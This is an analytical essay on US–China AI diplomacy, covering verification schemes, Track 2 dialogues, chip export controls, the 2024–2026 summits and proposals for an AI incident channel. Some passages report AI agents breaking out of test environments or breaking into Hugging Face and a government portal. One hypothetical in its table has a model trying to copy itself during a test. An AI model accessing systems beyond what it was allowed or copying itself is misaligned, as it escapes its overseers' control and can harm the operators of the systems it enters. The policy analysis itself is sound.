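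Researchers are trying to rely more on less intrusive verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the goal of making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take over eight years, by which time the gain from cheating might be close to zero. This delay would help even if China's leadership had no wish to comply, a case in which no reform of Chinese regulators could help.

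### Chinese sources in recent treaty work

Some Chinese scholars also want verification. In August 2026, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's CISS, wrote that the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating has the order wrong. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) calls for checks that are "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong accepts that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance.

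Dong's reasons would still force changes to ControlAI's plan. Dong argues that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect American companies, and that Beijing can't separate tests based on those companies' models from the companies' interests. A threshold chosen by Western campaigners would meet the same suspicion even if it were technically sound, so Chinese scientists would need to help set it. Dong praises the Cold War's on-site inspections, but for AI proposes tamper-evident records, tests that third parties can repeat, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's inner workings. These measures fall well short of inviting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, and Dong, as a scholar, can't commit the government even to these.

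In July 2026 MIRI published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo of Chinese statements meant to show that China is willing to engage. It quotes Xi's call that month for measures "to forestall loss of control" and a 2023 statement by China's UN ambassador that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These quotations are useful to a negotiator because they come from senior officials, and a Chinese delegation would find it hard to disown them.

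The memo is weaker as evidence of what China would sign. It places individual scientists such as Zeng Yi alongside Xi and the premier. It also says that CnAISDA was founded in June 2025, but that is when the Carnegie paper in its footnotes came out, and CnAISDA had launched in Paris four months earlier. None of the official statements it quotes accepts limits on training or foreign inspections of Chinese sites, and the memo doesn't discuss which Chinese body would enforce them.

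## How specialists' advice reaches governments and US–China talks

MIRI wrote its memo for people who might negotiate with China, but publishing is only one way to reach them. Some specialists take government jobs. Others join Track 2 talks, in which non-officials such as scholars and scientists meet foreign counterparts and may then brief their own governments. (Track 1 means talks between governments.)

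It is hard to show that specialists' advice changed a decision. When a government does what a specialist recommended, officials may have had the idea first, or an event such as the release of a powerful model may have convinced both officials and specialists. A draft that changed after a meeting or an official's statement about whose advice mattered would be good evidence, but the public record of US–China talks on AI contains very little of either.

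### Researchers who joined the government

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, attributes the key work on the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding wrote his first report. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

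The policy had precedents. Matheny had also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission publicly recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. Officials, unlike the commission, had the power to write such rules.

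The timing suggests that those officials' backgrounds mattered. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, when few people in government were thinking about AGI. People who had spent years thinking about advanced AI were more likely than most to see chips as the way to control it. The Commerce Department justified the controls mainly by the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, but Transformer reports that concern about AGI also played a part and grew among senior officials after ChatGPT's release.

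It is less clear how much the design of the controls relied on knowledge of China. Designing them took AI expertise, to judge that computing power would largely decide who led in AI, and knowledge of the chip industry, to identify which foreign machines Chinese chip factories couldn't replace. A specialist in Chinese politics would have been most useful for predicting how Beijing would respond.

Matheny's background was in existential risk and Buchanan's mainly in cybersecurity. Chhabra had worked on American strategy towards China at Brookings. CSET could have supplied more China expertise, since it employed people who translated Chinese documents and studied Chinese spending. Transformer doesn't report whether any of them influenced the design of the controls, or what the White House expected Beijing to do. So AI expertise very probably shaped the policy, but the evidence that China expertise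 did too is where people had worked, not any advice they are known to have given.

Open Philanthropy helped put specialists in positions to advise the government by funding CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship. During Biden's presidency, the fellowship placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. China-US Focus proposed a similar fellowship for 1,000 people a year who know China, but nobody has funded it.

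### Scientists meeting scientists

The Safe AI Forum runs the best-known Track 2 series on catastrophic risk, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Since October 2023, the series has brought together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

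Two months later, Chinese officials told an American delegation that such worries were academic. The agreement among eminent scientists evidently hadn't reached the officials, or hadn't convinced them. Some of the same ideas have since appeared in official Chinese texts. The 2026 safety framework, for example, warns about recursive self-improvement. The dialogues may have helped, but by then AI agents had broken out of test environments, which would have worried the drafters even without the dialogues.

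The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual conference backed by the CAC, is a more official setting. In November 2025 it published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report led jointly by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critic of the race claim. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but none are from an American university or AI developer. Everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or the conference.

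The text proposes a global system for governing AI, centred on the United Nations and guided by the vision of "a community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi Jinping's standard phrases. It criticises unnamed countries for export controls and "technological blockades", arguing that these have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. But it also has a section on preventing major global risks from AI. The familiar language may have made that section easier for Chinese companies and officials to accept, though it would put off most readers in the White House.

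In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The ministry is more likely to have influenced Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh than they are to have influenced it, because China had already backed UN discussions on governing AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

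### Advice in print

Publishing lets specialists from both countries give advice without an invitation from either government. Early in 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) advised governments on what to do with the summits that began in Britain in 2023. The memo has 30 authors, including Sheehan, Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng, Zeng, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies.

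They recommended that the summits stay focused on the most advanced AI and that a core group of countries set the agenda. Countries would qualify based on criteria such as their AI capabilities and authority over leading developers. China would almost certainly meet these criteria, so no host would have to defend a political decision to invite it, as Rishi Sunak had to in 2023.

The governments didn't do what the memo recommended. It came out just before the Paris summit, when the French hosts had already added topics such as culture and the future of work. The memo warned that an agenda this broad could draw the series into arguments about issues such as social media. India, the next host, called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, which didn't suggest a return to the narrower focus. The Chinese names on the memo are also limited evidence of agreement, because it says that authorship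 doesn't imply support for every recommendation.

Sheehan addressed his map of Chinese agencies more directly to American negotiators, and published it once the two governments had something to negotiate. They had held only one formal round of talks on AI before 2026.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Those talks began when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel for AI between the two governments. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. The Foreign Ministry department that covers North America led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science ministry, the NDRC and the CAC.

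Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. They had reason to be disappointed too, since the US had tightened the controls the previous October and was not going to give them up in Geneva. The American delegation also included one of the people behind the controls, which probably made the talks harder.

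The newspaper names only American participants and officials, so a Chinese account of the meeting might be quite different. The Americans disagree among themselves about what it meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials weren't much interested in AGI and so found talk of losing control abstract. He adds that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

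Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claims. He points out that leading Chinese developers openly complain that they lack computing power. The Los Angeles Times reports a related worry in Washington that Beijing will present itself as the weaker party to win concessions, as American officials believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

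If Sullivan is right, Americans should explain the danger better or wait for events to make it clear, but if Remler is right, they should bargain harder. Sheehan's more modest suggestion, that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department should lead China's side, would help in either case.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House's wording would still let a country use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

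Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but says it didn't seem particularly interested. The change of administration exposed a weakness of the staffing route, since the people who had learned from Geneva lost their jobs two months after Lima.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

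American interest in talks with China on AI revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, though its form was undecided. In the same week, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He may have been right about policymakers in general, but Trump's support was enough.

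Tsinghua CISS reports that Trump and Xi met between 13 and 15 May and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped the two countries approach AI more pragmatically, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains why Beijing was more willing to talk than it had been in Geneva. Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as hype, or as an excuse to restrict China's access. Then they began to worry that American companies would build powerful tools for cyberattacks and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expected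 Beijing to push ahead with its own AI agents.

According to Lee, the Mythos model achieved what two years of dialogues and memos had not. It also changed what the two countries were discussing. In Geneva, the Americans had asked Chinese officials to worry about AI that nobody could control, but Mythos was dangerous even if it did exactly what its American owners wanted.

Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, recommended guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence. He also wanted Washington to consider letting China use the most advanced models to protect its own infrastructure. The governments later set up a crisis channel, but this can't be credited to Triolo, because the White House was already planning one before he wrote and Xi had shown interest in 2023. His proposal on defensive access was more distinctive, so its adoption would have been better evidence of his influence,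 but neither government included it in the results announced in September or November.

### The Washington summit

The two governments planned to hold AI talks before Xi's 24 September visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng met the weekend before the summit. Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

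The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's list of results, which NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* takes from Xinhua, includes the same dialogue, channel and November round, but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

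The two governments described the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo called it an important pathway for global AI and repeated China's support for the UN. Before the summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

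A month after McGuire or Zeng might have hoped for something bigger, the governments had agreed on a channel and another meeting. McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations that this might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. He reasoned that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country wants to accept limits. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

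### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On 22 September, two days before Xi's visit, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. The White House said after the summit that both countries had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

China never said it had agreed. Its Foreign Ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction. Guo then kept saying "artificial intelligence". Someone who regularly reads Chinese diplomatic statements would recognise this at once as a polite way to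 decline.

The dispute over the term could cause trouble in an agreement. People who work on AI safety use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than any human, which doesn't exist yet. The administration uses it for any AI, including chatbots. If the two governments promised to control "SI", a future American official could argue that the promise covered only the far more capable kind, while a Chinese official whose text said "artificial intelligence" could argue that it covered all AI.

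Liu Chong of the Chinese think tank CICIR has recommended that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary of risk, and the dialogues at Tsinghua's CISS have also worked on clarifying terms. That advice looks better since September, when the new label gave negotiators another word to define while "incident" was still undefined.

### What to report through the channel

The American fact sheet didn't define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan. Bessent said the dialogue could also cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

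VOA asked several specialists what the channel should cover. Triolo suggested that one use would be responding when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan, the analyst who thinks Beijing sees runaway self-improvement as remote, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

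They were giving examples to a journalist and not drafting a protocol, but applying their examples to cases shows how much depends on the choice. The first two incidents in the table are real and the other two are invented:

| Incident | Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Sisson: accident or unexpected behaviour in research |
|---|---|---|---|
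| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a safety exercise | Report | Probably don't report | Report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | Don't report | Probably don't report | Depends on what the agent was doing |
| An AI-driven cyberattack accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai | Report | Report | Depends on how it began |
| A model tries to copy itself in a test and its developer stops it | Don't report | Don't report | Report |

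Chan's threshold would produce few false alarms, and a government could comply with it without revealing much. But it would have excluded the Hugging Face incident, which did more than any other to make people want a channel. Sisson's category would include near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. But it would also require each country to tell its main rival what its newest models had tried to do in the laboratory, and neither is likely to accept that soon. Triolo's trigger falls between the two. He thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

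Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. China is closer to meeting this condition than the United States because its companies already report to the authorities. The White House might learn about an incident from the news, and would have nothing to send through the channel until then.

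Sam Bresnick of CSET had the lowest expectations for the November meeting. He thought the most realistic goal was for each country to describe the risks it sees and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out more ambitious aims before leaving for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Mint, he said the two countries should use the talks there to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the direct channel for serious incidents. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

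Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

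The only definite result was one that Bessent described on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Neither government put the agreement in writing, so it is unclear which promise Xi accepted.

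Either version would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved, as Bessent wanted, but might only be approving what the machine had chosen. Liao recommended working out concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or escalate a war, which specialists could do without waiting for a summit.

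It is unclear whether the governments held the dialogue in Shenzhen. AsiaOne and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describe the presidents' meeting but mention no separate session on AI and no agreement on testing models or on what counts as an incident. The modest conversation about risk that Bresnick described may have taken place in private, but if not, the governments missed their own deadline.

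Export controls got in the way, as they had in Geneva. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he led the talks on AI safety.

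From McGuire's point of view this was consistent, since he wants tighter controls so that Beijing negotiates out of fear. To an official in Beijing it would look like the trap Sullivan described. It is too early to tell from the results who is right. China didn't walk out, which slightly supports McGuire's view, but it didn't accept any published limit either.

Chinese specialists mostly advised patience and follow-up. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the presidents had already reached consensus on many issues and that working teams should now put it into practice. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected both governments to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He said this could build trust for harder subjects such as AI. The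 presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The political cost of engagement

Specialists who want their advice used also have to consider that politicians may be criticised for taking it. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

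Some of the suspicion behind these attacks is reasonable, because Chinese scientists speak under political constraints. But calling them officials ignores the difference between a scientist with his own views and a diplomat following instructions. Kelly's group also had a commercial reason to oppose regulation, whoever was on the panel.

Bessent joined in, writing on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The following week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead. Within five months, Bessent and He Lifeng had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel.

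The attacks on Sanders are one episode, and no one has measured how many politicians or researchers avoid Chinese contacts because of them. They suggest that the risk of such contacts depends on who has them. It was hard to call Bessent naive for meeting Chinese officials because he was also promising to protect America's lead and restricting China's access to chips. A senator with no part in export controls lacks that defense, as does a researcher who may one day want a security clearance.
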